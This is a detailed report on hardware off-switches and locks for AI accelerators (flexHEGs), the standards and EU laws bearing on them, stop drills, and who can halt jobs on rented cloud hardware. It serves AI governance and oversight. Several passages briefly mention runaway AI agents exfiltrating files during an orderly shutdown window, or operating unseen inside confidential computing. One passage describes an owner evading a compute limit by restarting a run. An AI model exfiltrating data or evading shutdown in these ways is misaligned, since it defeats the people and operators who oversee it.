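A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor, a small computer with a published design, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, sign statements about what the chip has done, and block jobs that break a rule. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the AI chip and the guarantee processor.

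A limit on the total arithmetic in a training run shows why the guarantee processors have to work together, since each chip does only a small part of the job. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the count works like this:

1. Each guarantee processor starts with a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. It counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When its chip sends data to another chip, it attaches a list of every count it knows.
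4. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own list. Where both lists have the same entry, it keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of the list is the amount of arithmetic that could have contributed to the result.

Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

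An owner could try to evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, saving the model and reloading it as if it were new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could accept outside data only if an auditor had inspected it, or had seen its fingerprint some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

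The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from the owner. If it only has to support claims about the past, tampering just needs to leave visible marks that an inspector can find later. A promise about the future needs more protection, since an owner willing to be caught could break the seal and use the chip freely. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to detect the break, erase the secret keys and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing many tiny fuses.

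### What the owner gets in return

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes several protections for owners. The design and its rules would be open source, and owners could compile updates themselves from the published code. The device would send nothing without the owner's review and permission, and it should work without an internet connection. New rules could require signatures from several parties. If later rules became too strict, the owner might be able to return to a permanent basic set, which could, for instance, limit only how many chips work together. The 2025 report adds that the tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

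The 2025 report also concedes that some of the original protections are unlikely to be feasible at first. Davidad's condition that no later update could turn the lock into a surveillance tool requires firmware that can never change, and definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precise enough for that firmware to apply. The basic rules are also permanent, so if someone finds a security flaw in them, nobody can fix it on an owner's chip without the owner's cooperation.

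A government could still order an owner to send it reports. The owner would at least know what was in them.

### Whether the owner can opt out

The same hardware could leave the owner free to opt out or remove that freedom entirely, depending on its configuration.

| Configuration | Who decides the rules | Can the owner opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | The chip enforces none; the owner proves claims to others | Yes, by not proving anything, though others will notice |
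| Binding commitment | The owner, usually by agreement with someone else | Only when the agreed period ends |
| Shared rules | A group, such as several states | No, except by returning to basic rules if the chip has them |
| Operating licence | Whoever signs the licences | No; without a valid licence the chip stops or falls back to basic rules |

Petrie and colleagues conclude that verification without forced updates, either alone or perhaps with binding commitments, is probably the best way to keep to the spirit of Davidad's idea. They also describe an alternative, which is to block any chip that has not installed an update for, say, three months. That would make the chip as dependent on outsiders as one with a usage licence.

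Binding commitments are the most promising of the four for an owner who wants to be trusted but doesn't want to give up control permanently. The owner chooses the rules and knows when they will end. To avoid a sudden lapse, the owner can promise to renew well in advance. If a one-year commitment is due for renewal three months before it expires, a missed renewal gives the other party three months' warning that the owner may be planning to leave. Two rivals who each fear going first could take turns, committing a few of their chips at a time.

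A flexHEG cannot detect its owner's intentions, however it is configured. It could detect that a model was looking for weaknesses in a computer system, but not whether the owner meant to fix or exploit them.

### What engineers still had to solve in 2025

The enclosure is probably the hardest part. An NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid carry it out without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating in FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. They knew of no public break of these devices, but judged that a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures.

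Sealed hardware is also difficult to repair. A large enclosure with many accelerators is quicker to develop but more likely to contain a chip that fails, though spare chips inside would help. If the enclosure destroys chips when it detects tampering, false alarms could be costly. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose $3 million a year if false alarms destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year.

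Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's direct links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from its memory would take about 11%. Recording every operation is harder. At 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, a job on 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of records every second, so the guarantee processors would have to summarise them in real time.

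Rival states would also have to trust whoever made the parts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial security components would be good enough, partly because chip companies rush products to market. They suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. Either bloc could then stop the other from using a hidden backdoor. But a faulty or rigged processor could lock down a device whose owner had done nothing wrong.

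Work was under way in 2024 on a prototype built from ordinary components for less than $5,000 per unit, but its designers did not expect it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a $10 million to $100 million project could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing machines. If chip designers had to build the parts into new accelerators, those accelerators would take about four to eight years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

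## Standards and documentation for off-switches and locks

Published standards cover most of the parts of an owner-controlled off-switch, with detailed rules for emergency stops on factory machines, firmware protection and server power commands. None of the main standards puts these parts together, describes a switch inside an accelerator that its owner can disable, or specifies what the manual for such a switch should contain. A vendor that built one would have to write its own specification, and buyers would struggle to compare it with a competitor's.

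### What a stop button has to do

The best-developed rules are for the red emergency-stop buttons on industrial machines. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually cited as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression. The machine must then stay stopped, even if it receives a start command, until someone deliberately resets it. The reset itself must not start the machine.

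Many data centres would fail the last two requirements. If a scheduler moves a job to other servers after a power cut, it may restart something that a person stopped on purpose. A server set to turn on when mains power returns doesn't wait for a reset.

The standard has two categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. These are roughly equivalent to forcing a server off and shutting it down in an orderly way. The designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. A training job loses less work in an orderly stop. But if an AI agent is sending files to an outsider, it may finish during the 30 seconds that a scheduler normally allows before forcing a job to end.

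ISO also requires designers to make clear which machines each button stops, and to design the stop so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing it. AI owners are far from meeting the second requirement, because shutting down a data centre is so expensive for them.

Two features of the factory button don't suit a switch inside a chip. The button must be available at all times, so a stop that its owner can disable would contradict the standard. Anyone standing nearby can also press it. This makes sense on a factory floor, where the person can see the danger, but attackers could use a network command that worked for anyone. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the server's power button and the room's emergency power-off working at all times, and let the owner disable only the additional switch. The standard doesn't require this, because it applies to machinery and defines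 its stop categories by the power supplied to moving parts. It has been under periodic review since October 2025.

### Controllers and safe states

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology* (2024), covers the controllability of AI systems. Its definitions are also useful for hardware. A controller is an authorised person or other outside agent who controls the system, and a control point is a place where control can be applied, such as a physical switch. To hand over control, one controller releases the control points and then another takes them over. In a sale or a change of operator, there may be a gap between these two steps when nobody can stop the machine.

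The specification applies equally well whether an owner, a vendor or a regulator is in charge, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

It also treats every uncertain state as unsafe. If a server doesn't answer after a stop command, administrators following this rule would assume it was still running until they had checked. The specification includes guidance on testing and annexes with sample test documents, but these are written for AI systems in general, not for chips.

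IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024) covers mechanisms that bring a system to a safe condition when something goes wrong. According to a description on the European site StandICT, it includes procedures for certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. Such a grade would be very useful to someone buying an off-switch. But the sentence about certification is missing from the scope that IEEE (2024) published with the standard, so buyers shouldn't assume they can ask for a certified grade.

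Fail-safe design is harder for an accelerator than for a saw, which is nearly always safer when it stops. Stopping a training run is usually harmless, but stopping a service that a hospital relies on may not be. The vendor doesn't know how the chip will be used, so the owner should be able to choose what the chip does when signals stop arriving.

### Firmware rules and remote commands

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has guidelines on firmware, finalised in May 2018, that cover servers and components such as GPUs. The draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) distinguishes authentic updates from authorised ones. An update is authentic if it comes from the maker and nobody has altered it. It is authorised if someone with the right to approve its installation, normally the owner, has done so.

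Firmware that needs both the vendor's and the owner's signatures applies the same principle. The draft also defines physical presence strictly. A jumper would count, but using a remote console doesn't, and neither does any signal that malicious software on the machine could fake.

Regenscheid's draft treats security settings as "critical data", which the device should protect and be able to restore. A safety lock's on/off setting would presumably qualify. But the draft allows new firmware to reset these settings to their defaults if it can't use the old ones. If the default is "on", an update could turn a lock back on after its owner had disabled it, without breaking the guidelines.

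Two interfaces from DMTF, an industry standards group, would carry much of the communication. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component check another's identity and firmware. Redfish is a common web interface for managing servers. A check that uses both might go like this:

1. The management controller asks the accelerator which versions of SPDM and which cryptographic methods it supports.
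2. It requests the accelerator's certificates and checks that they lead back to a manufacturer it trusts.
3. It sends a new random number and asks for measurements.
4. The accelerator returns fingerprints of its firmware and settings, with a signature that also covers the random number.
5. The management controller makes the result available to administrators through Redfish.

Redfish also has standard commands for shutting a server down in an orderly way and for forcing it off, so an owner can use the same script on servers from several manufacturers. It has a standard setting for what the server does when power returns.

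Neither interface provides a common way to report that a usage licence is about to expire, who holds the signing key, or how many times someone has disabled a lock. Vendors can add their own fields for these, but software written for one vendor's fields wouldn't work with another's. It would be much easier to agree on a few shared fields than on a new chip.

### The two European laws

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The maker's instructions must describe the oversight measures.

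The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the AI system, not to the accelerator it runs on. The maker of recruitment software could comply with a button that stops the software, and NVIDIA would have no duty to add anything to its chips. The article also doesn't give anyone a right to disable a stop mechanism. A company that relied on a hardware switch to comply would need another way to stop the system before disabling that switch.

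The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies more directly to hardware, because it covers products with digital elements. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* reproduces the Act's rules on default settings. Products must be secure by default, and users must be able to reset them to their original state. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone them.

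A factory reset can change a lock's setting in ways the owner doesn't want. If the product ships with the lock on, a reset may turn it back on, and if it ships with the lock off, a thief may be able to remove the lock with a reset. The manual has to explain what a reset does to the lock and who can perform one.

An owner who fears that an update will restore a disabled control can opt out of automatic updates, but then stops receiving security fixes automatically. The act reduces this problem by requiring manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security fixes separately from updates that change what the product does. An owner could then install the fix and refuse the new feature, if the vendor had classified the update honestly. According to the act's introduction, automatic updates need not be on by default in professional networks where they could disrupt operations, so many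 data-centre products may not have them anyway.

The act's list of user instructions would cover part of a switch's manual. The list includes how to install security updates, turn off automatic updates and retire the product securely, as well as when support will end. The act doesn't require the vendor to state who else can stop the machine.

### Who could write the missing standard

DMTF could define the shared fields, and the CHIPS Alliance could add a disable order to Caliptra. The Open Compute Project already has a specification for changing a device's owner. IEEE authorised a follow-on project to its fail-safe standard in November 2024, but the group covers autonomous systems in general. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, is unfinished. It recommends the NIST guidelines, but its own headings for the root of trust and connected devices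 have only "TBD" under them.

For a standard that rival governments could rely on, Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with a temporary one based on existing technology. For a permanent standard, the body could examine existing designs, jointly commission a new design, or combine parts from countries that don't trust each other. They note that buyers are usually poorly placed to judge a chip's security.

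An owner who only wants to deter thieves doesn't need to wait for an international body to set a standard. A vendor could publish a complete description of its switch now, and other vendors could copy the format.

### What the manual must state

To use a switch safely, a buyer needs answers to the four basic questions, on triggering, disabling, visibility and lost signals, and also needs to know how long a stop takes and under what conditions the vendor measured that time. The manual should state whether the off setting survives a restart, an update and a factory reset. It should also explain what happens when the owner sells the machine, and list known flaws so the owner can work around them.

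The sheet below is for an imaginary switch that uses one-day licences, on an accelerator running at 1.7 GHz. The owner keeps six spare licences on the server and replaces each one as soon as the chip opens it.

| Entry | Imaginary licence switch |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Makes stolen accelerators useless; does not restrict what they compute |
| Trigger | The owner stops issuing licences; there is no instant stop command |
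| Key holders | Three of the owner's staff hold one key each, and any two can sign; the vendor has no licence key |
| Default on lost signal | The chip uses its current licence and six spares, then halts |
| Time to stop | 6 to 7 days at 1.7 GHz; up to 9.9 days at 1.2 GHz, its slowest working speed |
| How to disable | Two key holders sign an order naming the chip, someone moves a jumper, and the server restarts |
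| How to re-enable | The same steps with an "enable" order; the chip then needs a licence before it will compute |
| What disabling changes | The chip skips the licence check; nothing else changes |
| What disabling reports | A permanent counter goes up by one; the chip's signed measurements show the count and the setting, but the chip sends nothing unless asked |
| Updates and resets | The setting survives restarts and updates; new firmware needs the owner's signature as well as the vendor's; a factory reset turns the switch off and needs two key holders |
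| Test method | Load one-minute licences (1.02 × 10¹¹ cycles) on a spare server, stop renewing them and time the halt with a power meter |
| Resale | The seller signs a release, which erases the seller's keys and turns the switch off |
| Known flaws | Each restart wastes the rest of a licence; thieves can use the spares for up to six days of full-speed work; the owner can neither renew nor disable the switch after losing two keys; the vendor makes no claim about physical attacks |

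The first flaw is that each restart can waste nearly a whole day's licence. The spares cover six days of work if the owner can't issue new licences, but an unstable server that restarted six times during an outage could run out on the first day. A manual that promised "six days of protection" without mentioning restarts would be accurate only for machines that stayed on.

Losing two keys would be even worse, because the chips would halt within about a week and nobody could sign an order to disable the switch. The owner could sign a disable order for each chip in advance and leave the orders with an escrow agent. The sheet should specify whether the chip accepts orders signed long ago.

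The sheet also shows that this switch is no use against a runaway agent. The agent would have at least six days, so the owner would also need the management controller or the scheduler. A buyer might not have noticed this from a brochure that called the product a secure off-switch.

### Stop drills and measured times

A tester can check most of the sheet without seeing the vendor's source code.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
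|---|---|---|
| Stop | Triggers the switch during a realistic job | Every chip stops within the stated time |
| Hold | Tries to restart the job, including through the scheduler | Nothing starts until an authorised person resets the switch |
| Lost signal | Cuts the connection to whoever issues licences | The chip runs for the stated time, then halts |
| Off | Disables the switch, then triggers it | The chip keeps running |
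| Persistence | Restarts, updates and resets a disabled chip | The setting changes only as the manual describes |
| Resale | Transfers the chip to a second set of keys | The first owner's keys no longer work |

The fourth test matters most to an owner who wants the switch gone. It shows that the documented trigger no longer works, although it can't rule out a second trigger the vendor has kept secret.

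Drills should use real jobs, because a stop that works on an idle server may fail on a busy one. At the prices given earlier, an unannounced stop of a job on 1,024 accelerators costs about $1,536 on average, including the restart. Four drills a year would cost about $6,100, a small expense for a company with a cluster of that size.

But a few successful drills are only weak evidence that a switch is reliable. By the calculation used earlier for finding altered chips, a switch that failed 22% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 12 independent drills in a row, or three years of quarterly drills. To be 95% confident that a switch fails less than 1% of the time, the owner would need 299 successful drills. Stopping 128 servers at once doesn't count as 128 independent drills, since they probably run the same software and would all fail for the same reason.

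Stop time should run from when a person orders the stop to when the last accelerator stops computing. This includes the time needed to log in, get a second person's approval and send the command, any of which may take longer than the hardware takes to stop. The tester should measure the end point with a power meter or another independent instrument, because a status message could come from the software that has failed.

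Average stop times are misleading for large jobs. Suppose each server stops within ten seconds 99% of the time. If delays are independent, all 128 servers in a job will stop within ten seconds only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). For the whole job to stop that quickly 99% of the time, each server would have to do so about 99.992% of the time. Vendors should therefore publish the slowest results and the number of machines tested.

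Drills can't reveal a copied signing key or a hidden trigger in the firmware. An independent auditor could examine the code, watch the owner's staff create keys and compare chips from different batches. The auditor should also repeat some of the vendor's tests. The audit report should name the exact firmware version.

European law may not require an outside audit of a licence switch on an AI accelerator. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers can assess most products themselves. Tamper-resistant microprocessors need outside assessment, but a product's category depends on its core function. An accelerator's core function is arithmetic, so adding a licence switch might not make it count as a tamper-resistant microprocessor. Buyers could still ask for an audit in the purchase contract.

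### A common standard as a common target

If every accelerator had the same switch, a flaw in it could become the single point of failure that Reber warned about. The systems that distribute fixes are also at risk. *Technical Advisory Update Mechanisms* (2026), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes them as attractive targets. ENISA also expects AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos to increase the number of flaws manufacturers must assess and repair.

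A shared switch design could make serious flaws less common on average but more likely to affect every accelerator at once. Suppose five vendors, each with a fifth of the market, design their own switches, and each design has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, flaws would affect 10% of accelerators. If the vendors shared one design and extra scrutiny cut that chance to 2%, the average would also fall to 2%. But the chance of a flaw in every accelerator at once would rise from 0.001% to 2%. An individual owner would probably prefer the shared design, while a government worried about a nationwide shutdown might prefer five separate ones.

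However, vendors can share a standard without sharing a design. The flaw in AMI's management controllers, for example, was in AMI's implementation of the Redfish standard, not in the standard itself. Other manufacturers implemented Redfish with different code.

A standard can itself contain a flaw, perhaps a deliberate one. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The suspicion about DES was at least partly wrong, since researchers later found that the suspicious-looking part of the design protected it against an attack that was not public when DES was designed. Outsiders could not be sure of this for years because the designers had not explained their choices. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring a detailed justification of every design choice. They warn that this would be harder for a physical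 enclosure than for cryptography, which has better-established methods of proof.

Keeping each vendor's switch design secret would be a poor alternative. Attackers could still buy a chip and study it, but owners could not compare products or hire someone else to test them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that chips and the networks between them vary widely, so one circuit is unlikely to suit every machine.

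It would be better to standardise what owners and testers can observe: the commands, the reported settings, the documentation sheet and the tests. Vendors could then build the switch in their own ways, so a coding mistake would usually affect only one vendor's customers. Each owner could also hold different keys. The standard would also need a way to replace broken cryptography. This is fairly easy in firmware, but a key or algorithm wired into thousands of security blocks could not be changed for the life of the chip.

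## Who holds the switch when a cloud operator runs the hardware

A company that runs its own servers on its own premises controls the power button, the management controller and the scheduler. If it rents servers from a cloud operator, the operator controls some of these and can turn the machines off at any time. The company can still decide who reads its data, and sometimes which machines can use that data.

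Suppose a hospital wants to adapt a language model to its patient records. The job needs 64 accelerators in eight servers for 30 days. At $3 an hour per accelerator, it costs $192 an hour and about $138,000 in total. The hospital has five ways to run it.

### The same job in five places

On its own site, the hospital owns and operates the hardware, so it can use every control described so far. An outsider could stop the job only by breaking into the building or the network, or by cutting off the electricity.

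In colocation, the hospital still owns the servers but keeps them in another company's building. That company supplies the power, the cooling and often the internet connection. Its staff don't have the hospital's passwords, but they can cut the power. They can also refuse to let the hospital's engineers in, for instance during a dispute over rent.

If the hospital rents whole servers, it becomes a tenant. It installs its own operating system and has the administrator password, but the operator keeps the management controller and can use it to turn a server off. On servers with Sentry, the operator can also set the rules that Sentry enforces.

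If the hospital rents virtual machines, the cloud operator runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into several simulated ones. The hospital administers only its simulated machines. The hypervisor allocates processor time and memory, so the operator can pause the hospital's job without cutting the power.

In a managed model service, the hospital uploads its records and the provider trains and runs the model. The hospital has only an account, which the provider can close. If the provider rents its accelerators from another company, that company can also stop the job.

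| Arrangement | Who can stop the job | Who can keep it from restarting | Who can change its locks | Who can see that a lock has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers, own site | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital |
| Own servers, colocation | The hospital; the site's staff, by cutting power or the network | Either of them | The hospital; the site's staff only by tampering with the machines | The hospital |
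| Rented whole servers | The hospital; the operator | The operator; the hospital, if the data is encrypted and it withholds the key | The hospital in the operating system; the operator in the firmware and network | Each sees its own changes; the hospital may see some of the operator's through attestation |
| Rented virtual machines | The hospital; the operator | The operator; the hospital, if the data is encrypted and it withholds the key | The hospital inside its virtual machines; the operator everywhere else | Each sees its own changes; the hospital sees some of the operator's if it uses confidential computing |
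| Managed model service | The hospital, by cancelling it; the provider; any company the provider rents from | The provider | The provider, apart from a few account settings | The provider; the hospital only if the provider tells it |

The biggest change comes when the hospital moves from colocation to rented servers, because it loses the management controller. Many tenants accept this because of the price. Buying 64 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $1.92 million, enough to rent the same number for nearly 14 months.

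### What confidential computing hides from the operator

An ordinary hypervisor can read everything in a virtual machine's memory, including patient records. Confidential computing prevents this by having the server's CPU encrypt that memory with keys that neither the hypervisor nor the operator's operating system ever has. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the GPU, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that it requires a CPU that also supports confidential computing.

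How much a GPU encrypts depends on its generation. The H100, from the Hopper generation, encrypts the commands and data that travel between CPU and GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs. GPUs therefore have to exchange secrets through the CPU, which would badly slow a training job.

The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic as well. It is less clear whether it encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that it does, while *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says only that data there is protected. A hospital worried about someone physically tapping the chips should ask whether the memory is encrypted. It also has to encrypt the traffic between its eight servers separately, since NVLink connects only the GPUs inside each server.

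Before sending any records, the hospital can check the machine remotely through attestation. It needs two signed reports, one from the CPU about the software it loaded at launch and one from the GPU about its firmware and settings. The GPU releases the session keys only after both reports pass.

The operator decides whether confidential computing is on. Hopper GPUs have three modes: off, on, and a developer mode that works much like "on" but relaxes some protections for debugging. Whoever administers the physical machine sets the mode, and a change takes effect when the GPU restarts. A tenant with a virtual machine can't change the mode, but one that rents the whole server may be able to if the operator gives it access to the setting.

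The operator can disable this lock even though it exists to restrict the operator. It still works because the hospital can see the mode and refuse to send its records if the mode is wrong. Changing the mode later requires a GPU restart, which ends the job and clears the GPU's memory. But the hospital's check has to look for the mode specifically, because a job runs normally in developer mode and a careless tenant could accept a machine in that state.

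The hospital also has to trust the manufacturers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says NVIDIA's system is so closed that outsiders struggle to judge whether it meets its own security requirements. The choice of operators has also been narrow. In September 2025, only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s with confidential computing for regular use, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*.

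### Why the operator can still stop the job

Confidential computing is meant to protect a job's secrecy and integrity, so the cloud operator can't read it or alter it unnoticed, but it doesn't protect availability. Even an untrusted hypervisor still allocates CPU time and memory, as *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) describes. The operator can therefore give the job no processor time, disconnect it or turn off the server.

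Encryption can't stop a cloud operator from shutting down a tenant's job, because the operator supplies the electricity. Operators need this ability to reclaim machines from tenants that have crashed or stopped paying. An AI system running in a confidential virtual machine likewise can't use the encryption to avoid a shutdown, but the operator would have much more trouble noticing that a shutdown was necessary, because it can't see what the system is doing.

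With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an unexpected stop costs the hospital $48 of work on average. But if the same operator stores the checkpoints and the hospital loses access to them too, a stop on the last day of the job could cost it nearly all of the $138,000. Keeping a copy of the latest checkpoint elsewhere is therefore worth more to the hospital than most technical locks.

### Keys that the tenant keeps

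The hospital can make its data useless to the operator by keeping the encryption key. Systems of this kind normally use two keys. A data key encrypts the files, and a master key encrypts the data key, so the hospital can replace the master key without encrypting terabytes again. With confidential computing, it can also arrange for the data key to reach only machines that pass a check:

1. The hospital encrypts its model and records with the data key, encrypts the data key with the master key, and uploads the results. The master key stays in the hospital.
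2. When a rented machine starts, it creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It asks the hardware to sign a report that includes the public one.
3. The machine sends the report to the hospital's key server.
4. The key server checks the software, the firmware and the confidential-computing mode. If they are right, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the machine's public key.
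5. The machine opens the data key with its private key, decrypts the files and starts work.

The operator can copy the files at any time but can't read them. The hospital can later withdraw the key, but this has less effect than many people would expect.

Suppose that at noon the hospital sets its key server to refuse further requests. No new machine can now read the files on the operator's disks. But the eight servers already have the data key and the decrypted model in memory, so the job continues. At 12:30 it saves another checkpoint, encrypted with the same data key. At 3:00 one server crashes, restarts and requests the key. The key server refuses, the server can't rejoin the others, and the job fails. By then the job has used another three hours of computing, worth $576, while the hospital thought it had stopped.

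Withdrawal works as an off-switch only if the software on the machines erases the keys. The hospital could issue the data key for ten minutes at a time. If the software couldn't renew the key, it would wipe the key and the decrypted data from memory and exit. Attestation lets the hospital check that the machines are running software with this rule. The software also needs a clock that the operator can't slow down.

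This is much like a usage licence, except that it restricts one tenant's job and leaves the chip free for other work. It has the same weakness, because the job stops if the hospital's key server is down for more than ten minutes.

Withdrawing a key can't recall anything the job has already sent out unencrypted. It is also little use in a managed model service. The hospital's key may protect stored files there, but the provider normally has to decrypt the records to train on them and can read them while it does so.

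Many cloud companies let tenants manage their master keys inside the operator's own key service, which is convenient and reduces the risk of losing them. But if the operator suspends the account, the tenant can't reach the key, and a backup encrypted with it can't be decrypted even if the files are safe elsewhere. A key server in the hospital avoids this, though the hospital then has to keep it running and protect it from fire and theft.

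### Spending limits and contracts

Tenants can also restrict what their own accounts may do. A quota of 64 accelerators prevents a faulty script or an intruder from renting more. The hospital can require one password to start jobs and another to delete backups. Spending alerts offer limited protection because many only send a message, and billing figures can be hours late. If the hospital forgets to turn off its 64 accelerators and the alert arrives six hours later, it will already have spent $1,152.

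These limits need testing, like any other switch. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% the researchers had expected.

A contract can't keep a server running, but it can give the tenant time to move elsewhere. Standard terms often give the operator wide discretion. ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension and Termination* summarises Google Cloud's terms as allowing suspension if Google believes a customer's use poses a risk, if the customer breaks the agreement, if the law requires it, or if the customer hasn't used the services for more than six months. A tenant with enough bargaining power should ask for notice before any non-emergency suspension, a right to download its data afterwards, and a named contact who can reverse a mistaken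 suspension. It could also ask the operator to stop only the job that caused the problem.

Even very large tenants may have short contracts. In May 2026 Elon Musk said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was using SpaceX's Colossus data centres under a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the machines back if computing became very scarce, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. Ninety days would be plenty of time to move the work on the hospital's eight servers, but finding a replacement for an entire AI data centre could take much longer.

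By October, Anthropic had agreed to further deals that run into 2029. They would cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A term that long protects a tenant only if the operator can't end the deal early by giving notice.

### Customers who lost access

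In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner backed by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July. Employees lost access to Outlook email and the meeting program Teams. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, despite having paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

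Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary email and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, two days after cutting them off and before the court heard the case. Rediff (2025) reported that the court considered the immediate complaint resolved and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The lawsuit may have led Microsoft to restore the services sooner, but the court never decided whether a European sanction entitled an American company to cut off an Indian one.

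In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of a customer's services on its own initiative. On 6 August *The Guardian* had alleged that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's review found preliminary evidence that supported parts of the story, and on 25 September the company disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Its cybersecurity services to Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft is a company rather than a government and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

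This stop was much more selective than Nayara's, but it came 50 days after the article. According to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft withdrew its own services but probably didn't stop the unit from storing the recordings, and a customer that can move its data quickly has less need to appeal.

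The decision can also be automated. In May 2026 an automated action at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' programs and spends about $2 million a month with Google. Railway had no warning, and its services were down for eight hours, according to The Stack. Railway also ran programs on Amazon's cloud and on its own machines. Those programs kept running, but the system that directed traffic to them was in Google Cloud. Once the stored copies of its directions expired, nobody could reach them, InfoQ (2026) reported. Getting the account back didn't by itself restore the services.

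A tenant can lose its off-switch in the same way. If the hospital had kept its stop commands in one cloud and run its job in another, a suspension by the first operator could have left the job running with no way for the hospital to stop it without the second operator's help.

Customers of AI services have had similar experiences. In April 2026, a company lost all of its more than 60 Claude accounts at once. According to the company, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic gave no explanation and the only way to appeal was through a web form. A company that runs its own model on rented servers could at least restart it elsewhere from a backup. One that depends on a managed model can switch to a different model, but it may have to rewrite its instructions and test everything again.

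A cloud operator can cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. CUDO Compute, which rents out GPUs, decided to concentrate on dedicated clusters and reserved capacity. In its notice *Planned maintenance*, it told users of its public on-demand service that everything would stop on 25 March 2026 and that it would permanently delete any data still there. It advised them to make their own backups because the platform had no feature for backing up or moving virtual machines. Confidential computing would have kept their data secret, but it would not have prevented the deletion.

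### Cloud operators as enforcers of safety rules

Operators can cut off customers over sanctions or unpaid bills, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments also have them do it over dangerous AI. It compares cloud operators to banks, which check customers' identities, keep records and block suspicious payments on the state's behalf. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and few companies can supply them, so a regulator could reach many AI developers through a small number of operators. This approach could also be more precise than export controls, because an operator can withdraw computing power from a customer, while an exporter can't easily take back a chip.

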